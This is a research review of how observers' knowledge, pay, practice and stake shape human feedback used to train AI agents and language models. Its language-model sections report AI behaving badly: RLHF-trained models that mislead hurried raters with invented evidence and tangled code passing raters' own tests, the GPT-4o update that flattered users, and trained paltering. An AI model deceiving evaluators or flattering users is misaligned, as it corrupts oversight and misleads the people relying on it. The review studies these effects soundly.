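Showing the number had a clear effect for both models, even though people were free to ignore it. But calculating a clip's partial return or regret requires the true reward function, and a designer who already has that function doesn't need to learn it from people. The researchers present this method as a test of whether people can be influenced at all. The other two methods don't require a known reward for the task being judged, since training needs one only for the practice game and rewording needs none.

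Training people to use partial return made their answers fit the formula better but made the learned reward worse. The researchers traced at least part of the problem to most clips being the same length, which kept the partial return model from detecting a constant added to every step's reward. They added 50 artificial answers about pairs in which one clip reached the destination and the other ran for more moves without reaching it. With these additions, the partial return model learned good rewards more often from every group's answers. Getting people to follow a formula is therefore of limited use if the formula can't identify the reward from the clips they see.

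The test with a new game is closest to how a designer would use training. People learned the formula in the delivery game and then judged clips of a spaceship flying to Earth past asteroids, with different rewards. Among those trained in partial return, agreement with that model was 26 percentage points higher than in the control group. Training in regret made no difference.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning a second game tired people out. The regret group found it harder to focus than the partial return group (average ratings of 2.4 and 1.2, where 7 meant very difficult). They also rated themselves worse at working out the quantity (4.6 against 6.0, where 7 meant very good). But 2.4 is near the easy end of the scale, so tiredness may not explain everything. The researchers also note that the control group's preferences already fitted the regret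 model well, which left less room for improvement. They propose teaching people to judge regret intuitively instead of calculating it.

The learned reward still improved in the regret group, even though that group's answers fitted the model no better than the control group's. The researchers judged improvements in learned rewards by comparing curves, without a statistical test, so this one could be due to chance.

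Rewording the question is the easiest method. It had a modest effect when used to encourage partial return and no detectable effect for regret. The researchers also tried it in a version of the delivery game with tunnels that send the van to a random exit. When chance is involved, regret differs from the change in expected return, which counts a clip's rewards plus any improvement in the van's prospects, including improvement due to luck. The researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage people to judge by that change, but the question moved their answers significantly towards the regret model. The question intended to encourage regret had no significant effect on how well the regret model fitted. Wording can evidently affect answers, but the researchers couldn't reliably predict how.

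In every game without chance, the control groups, whom nobody tried to influence, agreed with the regret model more often than with partial return. Participants trained in partial return also rated their agreement with their rule at only 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for those trained in regret. Without chance, however, judgments that agree with regret also agree with the change in expected return. In the game with tunnels, the control group agreed with the change in expected return 67.8% of the time and with regret 65.9% of the time, which is too close to show which rule people use. Still, the results suggest that a designer might do better to give the learner a formula that looks ahead than to train people out of looking ahead.

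Most of these experiments had only nine or ten people in each group, so one or two unusual people could change a group's result. The experiment that showed people the number had about 40 in each group. The statistical tests treat each answer as independent, although each person gave up to 50, so the p-values probably make the findings look more certain than they are.

The researchers also excluded many participants for failing a quiz about the game or preferring a clip that ended in the worst possible outcome. In the main training experiment, they removed 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the group trained in regret, so some of the difference between the groups' results may come from who remained. Paying and briefing observers evidently doesn't guarantee that they understand the task. In the first rewording experiment, the researchers removed 33 of 60 people, although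 all of them had been taught the game and were paid about $15 an hour.

None of the three methods is designed to correct a false belief. An observer who thinks the ledge will crumble can learn to calculate regret perfectly and still get the wrong answer, because the calculation starts from that belief. Partial return is less vulnerable to this problem because it depends only on what happens within the clip. If observers can be persuaded to ignore what might happen afterwards, their fears about it should stop affecting their answers. However, partial return can't always identify the reward.

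### When people know that they are training an AI

People may also change their answers on purpose because they know that a machine will learn from them. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, studied this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Participants were always the second player and received offers of $1 to $6 from what they were told was either an AI or another person.

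In the first experiment, with 217 recruits, the researchers told about half the participants that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session. These participants rejected offers of $3 or less more often than the control group did, and so gave up some of their own money. They may have done so in the hope of better offers later, so the second experiment, with 339 recruits, included a group who were told that only other people would face the AI. This group also rejected more unfair offers than the control group, and did not differ significantly from the participants who expected to face the AI themselves.

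The sacrifice was small, at most 10 cents for rejecting a $2 offer, because the bonus was 5% of the participant's earnings in one randomly chosen round. The researchers also didn't say how the AI would learn, and participants may have had different ideas about what a rejection would teach it. Still, the results suggest that even poorly paid people may care what an AI learns and have their own goals for it, including how it should treat strangers.

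These participants were players, not observers, but a learner could misread an observer's feedback in the same way. It might take the extra rejections as evidence of how much money people want for themselves, when people were rejecting offers to teach the AI to be fair. Whether this is an error depends on the true reward. The extra rejections are misleading if the aim is to predict which offers people would normally accept, but they may be better evidence than people's ordinary choices if the aim is to learn how people want an AI to behave.

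The change in behaviour can also outlast the training. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants according to WashU's press release, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. The researchers invited people back to play again and told them their choices would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before still played differently, which the researchers interpret as a habit. A designer who wants to know how someone's teaching differs from their ordinary choices should therefore record the ordinary choices before the training starts.

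## Agents trained on the reactions of people who watch

People often react to machines without meaning to teach them anything, for example by scowling at a robot vacuum or raising an eyebrow at a car's cruise control. Such implicit feedback takes the observer no effort, but because nobody has asked them a question, a designer can't reword the question or teach them a rule for answering it. The observer judges by whatever internal model they already have. The learner also has to interpret a frown before it can treat the frown as evidence about reward.

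Cui and colleagues designed EMPATHIC to learn from faces in two stages:

1. Observers watch an agent do a task whose reward the researchers know, while a camera records their faces. A neural network learns to predict the reward of each event from the observer's face.
2. A new agent does a task whose reward it doesn't know. The network reads the face of someone watching, and the agent uses the result to work out what that person wants.

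The network sees only the face and never what the agent is doing, so researchers can carry it over to other tasks.

The labels in the first stage come from the task. When the agent crashes, the network is trained to treat the observer's facial expressions over the next few seconds as a reaction to something bad, which is correct only if the observer minds the crash. The true reward in this stage is therefore the designer's, and observers have to share it. In the second stage, Cui and colleagues define the true reward as the observer's own.

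### Giving observers a stake in the score

The training task, Robotaxi, showed a yellow bus on an 8-by-8 grid. The bus earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. It switched at random between heading for passengers, roadblocks and parked cars, so observers had both successes and failures to react to.

Cui and colleagues took three steps to make observers want what the task rewards. First, they tied observers' pay to the score. Each observer started with $12 in poker chips and paid $4 to lease the bus for each of three sessions. After each session the researchers added or removed chips at a dollar per point, and at the end observers exchanged their chips for a gift card. Second, the researchers told observers in advance what each event was worth. Third, they let observers drive the bus for a practice session, so that their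 reactions wouldn't change as they learned the game.

Observers chose their vehicle, which affected only its appearance but was meant to make them care more about how it performed. The researchers said only that they were filming reactions "for research purposes", because they wanted the reactions to be natural. The 17 observers were mostly computer science students, with an average age of 20.

### What the faces revealed

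Six of the researchers first tried the task themselves. They watched recordings of observers' faces next to a version of the game that disguised the objects, and ranked the three objects by reward. On average they ordered 60% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The best scored 78% and was the only one who did clearly better than chance. Faces therefore contain some information about reward, but most people find it hard to extract.

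The network also ranked the objects better than chance in sessions it hadn't trained on, though these involved the same 17 people (p = 0.002). This result depended partly on gestures, such as nods and frowns, that two researchers had marked in the videos by hand. Without those marks, the network still did better than chance, but the evidence was weaker (p = 0.02).

Observers tended to frown after bad events and nod after good ones. Smiles were among the most common gestures but were not linked to either positive or negative reward, although several earlier systems had treated every smile as praise. People smile from amusement and frustration as well as satisfaction. Observers also reacted in much the same way to roadblocks and parked cars, even though they knew that one carried five times the penalty of the other. Their faces seem to have shown whether an event was good or bad more clearly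 than how good or bad it was.

Cui and colleagues also tried to predict other quantities from faces, including how each action compared with the best one, which is close to the regret that other researchers think people judge by. These models did no better than predicting the average. The researchers suspect this is because two neighbouring moments can have different labels but nearly the same face, which makes the network harder to train. Rewards in Robotaxi are usually several steps apart, so they cause less of this problem. The failure therefore isn't good evidence that faces follow reward instead of regret.

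Fourteen of the observers also watched a robot arm sort rubbish. They earned $2 for each can it recycled and lost $1 for anything else it put in the bin. The researchers adapted the Robotaxi network to score each of eight runs and averaged the scores across observers. The resulting ranking had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the true ranking (p = 0.034), where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the average result of guessing. The network had evidently learned something that holds across tasks. But these were the same people, again paid and told what each outcome was worth, so the test provides little evidence about observers who aren't.

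In the most demanding test, ten new people watched the bus live. The agent started with all six possible orderings of the three rewards equally likely, updated their probabilities from the observer's face, and drove according to the most likely one. In nine of the ten sessions, it earned more than a random driver would. In seven, it ended with an ordering that put passengers first, which random guessing would do a third of the time.

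### Taking away pay, information and practice

The ten live observers were friends of the researchers, who ran the sessions in their own homes because of the COVID-19 pandemic. The observers received no pay and had no practice drive. Cui and colleagues suspect that both omissions made the results worse, but they had no comparison group of paid or practised observers, so they couldn't measure the combined effect or separate the two. Friends may also have wanted the study to succeed, which would have given them some stake in the outcome even without pay. The network had already been trained on the facial reactions of the paid group.

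EMPATHIC therefore did not test what happens when observers lack pay, information or practice. The rest of this analysis is reasoning about what would probably happen if researchers removed one of these from the first stage and kept the other two.

Without pay, some observers would lose interest and others might root for the crashes. Losing interest would make nods rarer, while rooting for crashes would make them less reliable. Suppose that paid observers nod at 40% of passenger pick-ups and 10% of crashes, and that the two events are equally common. A nod then means a pick-up 80% of the time. If unpaid observers nod half as often at both, that figure stays the same, and the researchers need twice as much video to collect as many nods. But if a third of the observers enjoy crashes and instead nod at 10% of pick-ups and 40% of crashes, a nod means a pick-up only 60% of the time, however many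 people the researchers record.

In EMPATHIC, an observer's odd taste would also distort how the network interprets the reactions of everyone who watches later, including people who want exactly what the designer wants. When someone compares clips, an odd taste distorts only the reward fitted to those answers.

Pay matters less in the second stage, where the agent is supposed to serve the observer. An observer who enjoys crashes and gets a bus that crashes has received what they wanted. The live sessions did not reflect this, because the researchers graded the bus by the designer's score. If an observer had found the crashes funny, the result would have counted as a failure of the method even if the network had interpreted that person's reactions perfectly.

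Removing the point values would probably do little harm in Robotaxi. Most people can guess that passengers are good and crashes are bad, and although they couldn't guess the exact penalties, observers' expressions barely differed between the two kinds of crash anyway. Removing the values would do much more harm in a task whose reward contradicts common sense. If the designer wanted the bus to clear roadblocks by driving into them, uninformed observers would frown at every success, and the network would learn that a frown means success. Paying observers couldn't fix this by itself, because they can't root for a score they don't understand, though the chips they won or lost after each session might give them a hint.

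Without the practice drive, observers would not know that the bus has to turn at the edge of the map, and they might take a forced turn for a mistake. This would have little effect on the first stage, because the network trains only on pick-ups and crashes, whose results anyone can see. Robotaxi also has few delayed consequences, as Cui and colleagues acknowledge, so observers have little chance to form false beliefs about what will happen next. Such beliefs are more likely in the cliff task, where an inexperienced observer would wince at the ledge even though it is firm. In the second stage, even an accurate reading of that wince would mislead the agent.

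With practice, people may judge a machine better but react less visibly as they get used to it. For *REACT*, Candon, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) recorded the faces of 72 people who played six games of Space Invaders with a robot teammate. People's faces moved less when the robot crossed to their side of the screen to help in the last two games than when it did so in the third and fourth. The robot helped at a different point in the last two games, which could explain some of this difference. But reactions had already weakened between its first visit in the third game and its last in the fourth, when its strategy was the same. In a second task, in which a robot took people's photographs, reactions declined slightly over the session.

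Pay, information and practice may also interact, so removing two at once, as the live sessions did, could do more or less harm than the sum of their separate effects. An experiment to test this would need to vary all three independently in the first stage and then evaluate each resulting network on the same new observers.

### A leaderboard in a museum

*Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which 561 visitors to the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam trained an agent to play a version of Super Mario. Li, Hung and Whiteson count 352 children among them. Visitors spent up to 15 minutes training the agent, pressing one key for good behaviour and another for bad. The agent used TAMER, a method that learns to predict the trainer's approval and takes the action it predicts the trainer will approve of most.

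The experiment randomly varied whether visitors saw a leaderboard with the scores of relatives or friends training their own agents in the same room, and whether they were told that their facial expressions would also train the agent. In fact, only their key presses trained it.

*Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2016) reports that a leaderboard improved the final agents (p = 0.035) and helped the best trainers most. This is experimental evidence that observers teach the designer's task better when they have a stake in the designer's score, but it doesn't show why. Competition may have changed what people wanted from the agent, or only made them pay more attention. The agents learned from deliberate key presses, so the result doesn't directly concern reactions.

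Li and colleagues trained a neural network to predict, from two seconds of video of a person's face, whether the person was pressing the good key or the bad one. They tested it on people who weren't in the training data.

| | No leaderboard | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Not told to use their faces | 66% | 73% |
| Told to use their faces | 70% | 78% |

Guessing would be right about half the time. Faces were easier to read when people had a leaderboard or were told to use their faces, probably because they exaggerated their expressions. Faces were hardest to read among the visitors who had neither. These visitors came closest to giving everyday implicit feedback, although they too sat in front of a camera and had agreed to be recorded.

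To test whether 66% or 78% accuracy is good enough, the researchers repeated the training on a computer, replacing each recorded key press with the network's prediction. In the three groups with lower accuracy, the agents learned little more than they did from random feedback. In the group with the highest accuracy, they reached about 10 points, compared with about 20 when the network's predictions were replaced by perfect ones. Both scores are low in a game that gives 100 points for finishing a level. The test used only moments when people had decided to press a key. A working system would have to handle all the other moments, when a smile may have nothing to do with the agent.

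Key presses reflect the trainer's judgment, which can differ from the designer's, and in the museum the two seem to have differed. Agents' scores rose early on and then fell. Li and colleagues noticed that trainers first taught Mario to run to the right, which finishes the level, and then moved on to tricks such as collecting mushrooms. Mushrooms earn nothing under the official scoring, and to teach this the trainers had to make Mario stop and turn back. The trainers may have been getting what they wanted even as the scores fell. The score was on the screen throughout, so evidently not everyone who saw it tried to raise it.

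The researchers gave visitors no time to practise because they worried that people would tire of showing emotion. They excluded 63 people from the analysis. Three of them had never played Super Mario and couldn't judge how well Mario was doing, while others had misunderstood the instructions or pressed the two keys alternately without regard to the game. The published results therefore describe volunteers who had some idea of what they were watching.

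### Asking observers what they thought

In *Self-Annotation Methods for Aligning Implicit and Explicit Human Feedback in Human-Robot Interaction*, Zhang, Narcomey and colleagues (2023) also took their labels from the observers, but asked for them only after the interaction. Forty people sat for a robot photographer that told jokes, adjusted its camera and sometimes turned away from them. They then watched a video of the session and rated each of the robot's actions from 1 to 7 for skill, social appropriateness and entertainment.

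Labels like these don't require observers to share anyone else's goal. Everyone received $20 regardless of how well the robot did, and nobody told them what counted as good photography. Separate ratings could also make smiles easier to interpret. A joke can be entertaining and still delay the photograph, and a network that predicts only one score can't learn that the smile was a response to the joke.

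A neural network then predicted the ratings given by people who weren't in its training data. Its predictions of skill were off by 1.16 points on average, significantly less than the error from always guessing the average rating. Its predictions of appropriateness and entertainment were not significantly better than that guess. The result for skill may have little to do with faces, because the network also received the type of action the robot had taken. If most people give a robot photographer low marks for turning away, knowing the action is enough to improve the prediction. A fairer test would compare the network with the average rating for each type of action.

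Observers' own ratings are also limited by memory. People found it harder to remember what had happened when they rated three photographs together than when they rated each one straight away (3.15 against 2.08 on a seven-point scale). Ratings also reflect observers' false beliefs. If a robot turned away to check the light and the sitter took this for a fault, the low rating would accurately record the sitter's mistaken judgement. Zhang and colleagues did not train a robot on the predicted ratings.

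### Brain signals with the designer's labels

Studies of brain signals have mostly gone back to using labels set by the designer. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) recorded 25 people with a headband that uses infrared light to track blood flow at the front of the brain (fNIRS). Participants watched agents play Lunar Lander and Flappy Bird and move a block with a simulated robot arm. In other sessions they controlled the agents themselves.

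While people watched, an agent that normally played well started playing badly at a random point, and the researchers labelled everything from then until the end of the episode as bad. For finer labels, they measured how far each action was from the choices of ten near-optimal policies. Neither kind of label depends on what the participant thought. For example, one version of the failing robot arm moved smoothly to the wrong place, and this was labelled bad even though an observer who had lost track of the goal would have seen nothing wrong.

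The researchers measured how well a classifier separated good from bad play with the F1 score, which balances missed failures against false alarms. Chance performance is about 0.50. When the classifier had trained on data from the same observers, it scored between 0.61 and 0.72 in the three tasks. On observers it had never seen, it scored between 0.44 and 0.54. Calibrating it with a fifth of the new person's data raised the range to between 0.52 and 0.57, still close to chance.

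Participants described watching Lunar Lander and Flappy Bird as "boring", and the researchers think this may have weakened the signal. When the classifier distinguished three levels of play in Flappy Bird, it scored 0.35 for watchers, barely above the chance level of 0.33, and 0.51 for players. This fits the idea that bored observers give less information. But playing takes more effort than watching, and the classifier may have detected that effort instead of a judgement about the play.

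In July 2026 the same laboratory used these recordings to train a simulated robot arm. In *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026) added recorded actions to the arm's training and raised or lowered each action's estimated value according to a classifier's reading of the person's brain activity. The arm learned faster than it did from the recorded actions alone. Adding the brain signal to the reward, rather than using it to adjust the estimated values, made almost no difference.

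When the researchers deliberately corrupted the classifier's output, the benefit shrank, so they conclude that the benefit came from the brain signal. But the output may instead work as a noisy copy of the designer's labels, which the classifier had learned to predict using data from these same participants. Corrupting such a copy would also make it less useful. The researchers acknowledge that the labels are "not guaranteed to reflect the participant's true judgment".

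Other studies use the brain's electrical response to noticing a mistake, which electrodes on the scalp can detect. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025) replayed recordings from 12 people who had watched a robot in an earlier experiment, using them as feedback for a simulated arm learning to carry an object past obstacles. The arm succeeded 22% of the time without the signal, 37% when the signal had moderate weight, and 14% when it had more. The researchers suggest that at the higher weight, noise in the signal made the arm too cautious.

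Kim's (2025) master's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, used the same recordings but reached the opposite conclusion about weight, finding that the heaviest of three settings worked best. The weights aren't directly comparable, because the thesis turns the signal into a bonus of between 0 and 1 at every step, while in the later paper the reward from the signal can be negative. Late in training, the arm in the thesis succeeded 39% of the time with this bonus. It almost never succeeded when it received reward only for success and collisions, and it succeeded 54% of the time with a detailed handwritten reward. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025), an earlier paper on the same system, reports results comparable to those with a handwritten reward.

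Kim's motivation is that people like a robot to keep well clear of obstacles, even if it takes longer, and that this preference is hard to write down. The experiment can't show that the arm learned this preference. None of the 12 people ever saw the arm, so a replayed response carries information about the arm's behaviour only if somebody else has decided whether it just made a mistake. The labels used to train the classifier also recorded whether the original robot had made an error, not whether the observer minded.

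The table compares what the observers in these studies had to go on.

| Study | Pay | What observers knew about the goal | Practice | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues, first stage | Tied to the score | Value of each event | One drive | Designer's reward |
| Cui and colleagues, live sessions | None | No change reported | None | None collected |
| Li and colleagues | Volunteers | Score on screen | None | Observers' key presses |
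| Zhang and colleagues | $20, whatever the robot did | Three qualities to rate | Almost none had met the robot | Observers' ratings |
| Santaniello and colleagues, watching | Not reported | Task instructions | None reported | Near-optimal policies |
| Kim and colleagues | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Whether the robot erred |

Among the studies that use the designer's labels, only EMPATHIC reports tying observers' pay to the designer's goal. The others have to assume that observers agree with the designer about how well the agent is doing. Their data can't test this assumption, because any disagreement looks like a classifier error. If an observer prefers a slow, careful landing to a quick one, and their brain responds accordingly, a classifier that reads the response correctly is scored as wrong. The poor transfer between people in the fNIRS study could therefore come from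 differences between brains, from boredom, or from differences in how people judged the same agent. Asking each observer to rate a few of the episodes they had just watched would help separate these explanations.

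## Language models rated by hurried, lay or unpaid people

People who train a language model with their feedback judge its written answers. They can often check an answer by rereading a passage or running a program, but only if they have the knowledge, time and willingness to do so. They may have no stake in the result, even if they are paid. Most studies of language models vary several of these factors at once.

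### Skilled raters with three minutes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human approval makes a model more convincing without making it more accurate. The true reward, set by the designers, depended only on correctness. In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choice. In a programming task, it wrote a program that had to pass a set of tests, 34 on average.

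The raters had relevant skills and an incentive to judge accurately, but little time. The 35 people who judged answers to the reading questions were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes for each answer and earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. The ten who judged programs were students with Python experience. They could run the code and had ten minutes for each program.

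The researchers trained small models against three stand-ins for human approval. For reading, they used reward models, networks that predict people's judgements. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. The table compares raters' judgements of the models before and after training.

| Task | Source of the reward | Approval, in points | Wrong judgements | Wrong answers accepted |
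|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | People's judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading | Votes from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | The two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first row, the raters ended up doing worse than a coin toss.

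Raters used the full three minutes on the reading answers both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's (558 seconds against 540). Laziness therefore doesn't explain why they accepted more wrong answers. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness itself, the models became more accurate and raters' acceptance of wrong answers rose far less.

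After training, the reading model invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that raters found hard to follow, so they relied on a few simple tests of their own. One program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set.

None of these models was trained on feedback from the hurried raters who graded them. The feedback behind the first row came from people with no time limit, and the feedback behind the second came from votes by visitors to a public website. The programming reward comes closest to training by hurried people, because the researchers modeled it on raters in a pilot, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The study had no group with more time or less skill, so it can't show how much of the raters' error came from the time limit.

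### Was the training realistic?

In the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined that paper's code and found that the model trained to answer questions about passages had little chance to learn the truth. The software cut the passages so short that the model couldn't have worked out the answer in about 86–88% of cases. The reward models were never given the passage, so they could reward an argument only for how it sounded.

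They then repeated the training that used a general reward model, this time with the full passages and a newer model, Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the failure to learn, while the newer model or other changes to the set-up may explain why accuracy no longer fell.

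In their rerun, they did not repeat the human study or retrain the model in the first row of the table. They found that the software for the programming task had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs. This may have encouraged dense code, but they didn't test a corrected version.

In a reply printed in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, the original researchers defend both choices. They point out that common training software also cuts long texts, and say they withheld the passage because people in a hurry can't check a long article either. On this account, the reward model had the same kind of partial information as the evaluators who watched the robot hand on video.

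The human results still show that these particular models misled skilled, paid people, but they are weak evidence that ordinary training produces such models. In the corrected run, training with a reward model built on general human preferences made the model right more often, presumably because a true argument is easier to make convincing when the passage supports it.

Later work has found that approval and misleading language can rise together. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), more than 80% of a model's answers got the top rating after training on feedback, a 48% increase. In marketplace tasks, the same training increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims, weasel words and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

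### Thumbs up from ChatGPT users

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users. The update also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong.

The first, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes the cause in general terms. It says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

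The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked good on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

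A modest change in weights can be enough to make a flattering answer outscore a candid one. Suppose the primary signal scores the candid answer 1 point higher, and the thumbs data score the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the thumbs data carry a fifth of the weight, the candid answer wins by 0.4 points (0.8 − 0.4), but if they carry two fifths, it loses by 0.2 (0.6 − 0.8). OpenAI did not give the real weights.

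OpenAI's tests missed the problem partly because none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. Results from the existing evaluations generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, though their concerns were mostly about tone and style. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". The A/B test relied partly on the same kind of thumbs ratings as the training, so it was unlikely to expose an error that users shared.

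OpenAI writes that user feedback can "sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and that this probably amplified the shift, but it calls this an early assessment. Neither account reports retraining the model without the thumbs data. The episode is good evidence that a model can please its users while departing from its designer's goal, but it doesn't show how much the unpaid feedback contributed.

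These users did have some stake in the answers, since they had asked the questions and would live with the answers they got. But a thumbs-up can't record whether the advice was still good a month later, and OpenAI said it would give long-term satisfaction more weight. If the true reward were what people enjoy while reading, the same ratings would have been correct.

A model can be sycophantic for reasons other than human feedback. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested possible causes separately and counted agreement as a fault only when the user's claim called for correction. Two of its tests used no human ratings. The first placed a matching profile of the user just before the question, which increased inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models. The second trained a small model on scores from an automated judge.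 The model agreed inappropriately about 3 points more often when the judge's criteria stressed values such as supportiveness than when they played those values down.

### What volunteers vote for

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public website where visitors compare language models for free. A visitor writes a question, reads two answers without knowing which models wrote them, and votes for one, for a tie or for "both are bad". *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) points out that the data come only from people who chose to visit and vote.

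Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared Arena's voters with two groups of recruited raters. They used a language model to score how much each answer agreed with the user, and its judgments matched those of human experts about 92% of the time. The figures below give the share of comparisons in which people preferred the answer that agreed more with the user, minus the share in which they preferred the one that agreed less.

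| | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | Visitors with their own questions | Crowdworkers posing as the user | Annotators in five countries |
| All claims | +8.6% | +10.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid factual claims | +14.2% | +14.5% | +4.1% |
| Invalid moral or personal claims | +23.4% | +3.4% | −2.3% |
| Low-stakes claims | +7.8% | +12.5% | +1.0% |
| High-stakes claims | +16.3% | +2.9% | +1.8% |

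The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it is sensible, because a good answer should agree with a valid claim. This counts against the simple theory that human raters teach models to flatter. But Arena's voters favoured agreement most when a user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, and they favoured it more when the stakes were high.

One possible explanation is that their own conduct was in question. A personal stake would then make feedback worse, whereas in EMPATHIC it was meant to make feedback better. The comparison can't establish this, because the three datasets also differ in their questions, models and instructions.

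Volunteers respond to presentation too. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. If two models would otherwise win equally often, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than the other has an expected vote share of about 54%, or just under 53% after adjusting for length, language and other formatting. More varied vocabulary has a slightly larger association, at about 54%.

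Bold text mattered much less to people who had continued the conversation before voting. The extra reading may have led them to rely less on appearance, but they chose to continue, so they may have been more careful from the start.

These votes still contain much information about the models' ability. The ranking from the raw votes correlated at 0.72 with a broad index of benchmark results and at 0.75 with a test of difficult science questions. Adjusting for formatting did not improve the match with any of the seven benchmarks the researchers used. They can't tell whether bold text sways voters or better models also lay out their answers more clearly, and they recommend publishing both rankings.

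Unpaid people are not necessarily careless. *RSI Arena* (2026) collected votes online and at a conference on language models, and mixed in some pairs where one answer was off-topic. Voters passed 100 of these 102 checks. However, nearly a quarter of the ordinary votes failed the organisers' quality checks, which included whether the voter had enough time to read both answers. An off-topic answer is far easier to spot than a subtle mistake, so the off-topic pairs test attention more than knowledge.

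Some voters may be trying to change a model's rank rather than report which answer they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) cites evidence that such strategic voting could push a model up Arena's ranking. Voters also change with experience. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) attributes harsher judgments of models to rising standards.

### Experts and lay raters on the same answers

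Comparing experts with lay raters comes closer to isolating the effect of knowledge. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Users Cannot See*, using GPT-5.6's answers to people who had vented or asked for advice on Reddit. They measured whether each answer soothed the poster, reframed the situation or endorsed the poster's view of who or what was to blame. Two clinically trained raters and 94 lay adults used versions of the same detailed checklist, with about three lay raters for each answer. In the table, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

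| Agreement between | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert and the other | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Lay average and expert average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max and expert average | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 and expert average | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The lay raters erred mostly by missing endorsement. A majority of them noticed it in only 18 of the 30 cases that both experts had marked, but they seldom reported it where the experts agreed there was none. With so few cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be between 42% and 75%. The experts also found endorsement hard to judge, and agreed with each other no better than the lay average agreed with the expert average. Averaging smooths out individual quirks, so this comparison makes the lay raters look somewhat better than any one of them was.

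Chi and colleagues had the model answer every post three times, once without a role, once as a friend and once as a therapist. The friend answers endorsed more and reframed less than the therapist answers, yet lay raters found them about equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 out of 4). Training on these ratings would therefore do little to increase or reduce endorsement. The raters had a checklist, payment and no reported time limit, so lack of knowledge is a plausible reason for the similar scores. However, they were judging advice to strangers, and people in distress might rate the same answers differently.

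In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had five physicians and ten laypeople rate three models' answers to 30 health questions. The physicians' ratings differed between the models, while the laypeople rated all three favourably. But the physicians scored qualities such as accuracy and potential harm, and the laypeople scored trustworthiness, clarity and whether they could act on the advice, so the same answer could deserve different marks from the two groups.

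Lay raters also differ among themselves. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026) describes a study in urban India in which people with more education chose the chatbot Verity over its rival 64% of the time, compared with 28% for people with less education. An average over both groups would not describe either one. Several participants judged the chatbot by their beliefs about what doctors do, and thought a consultation without a prescription was worth little.

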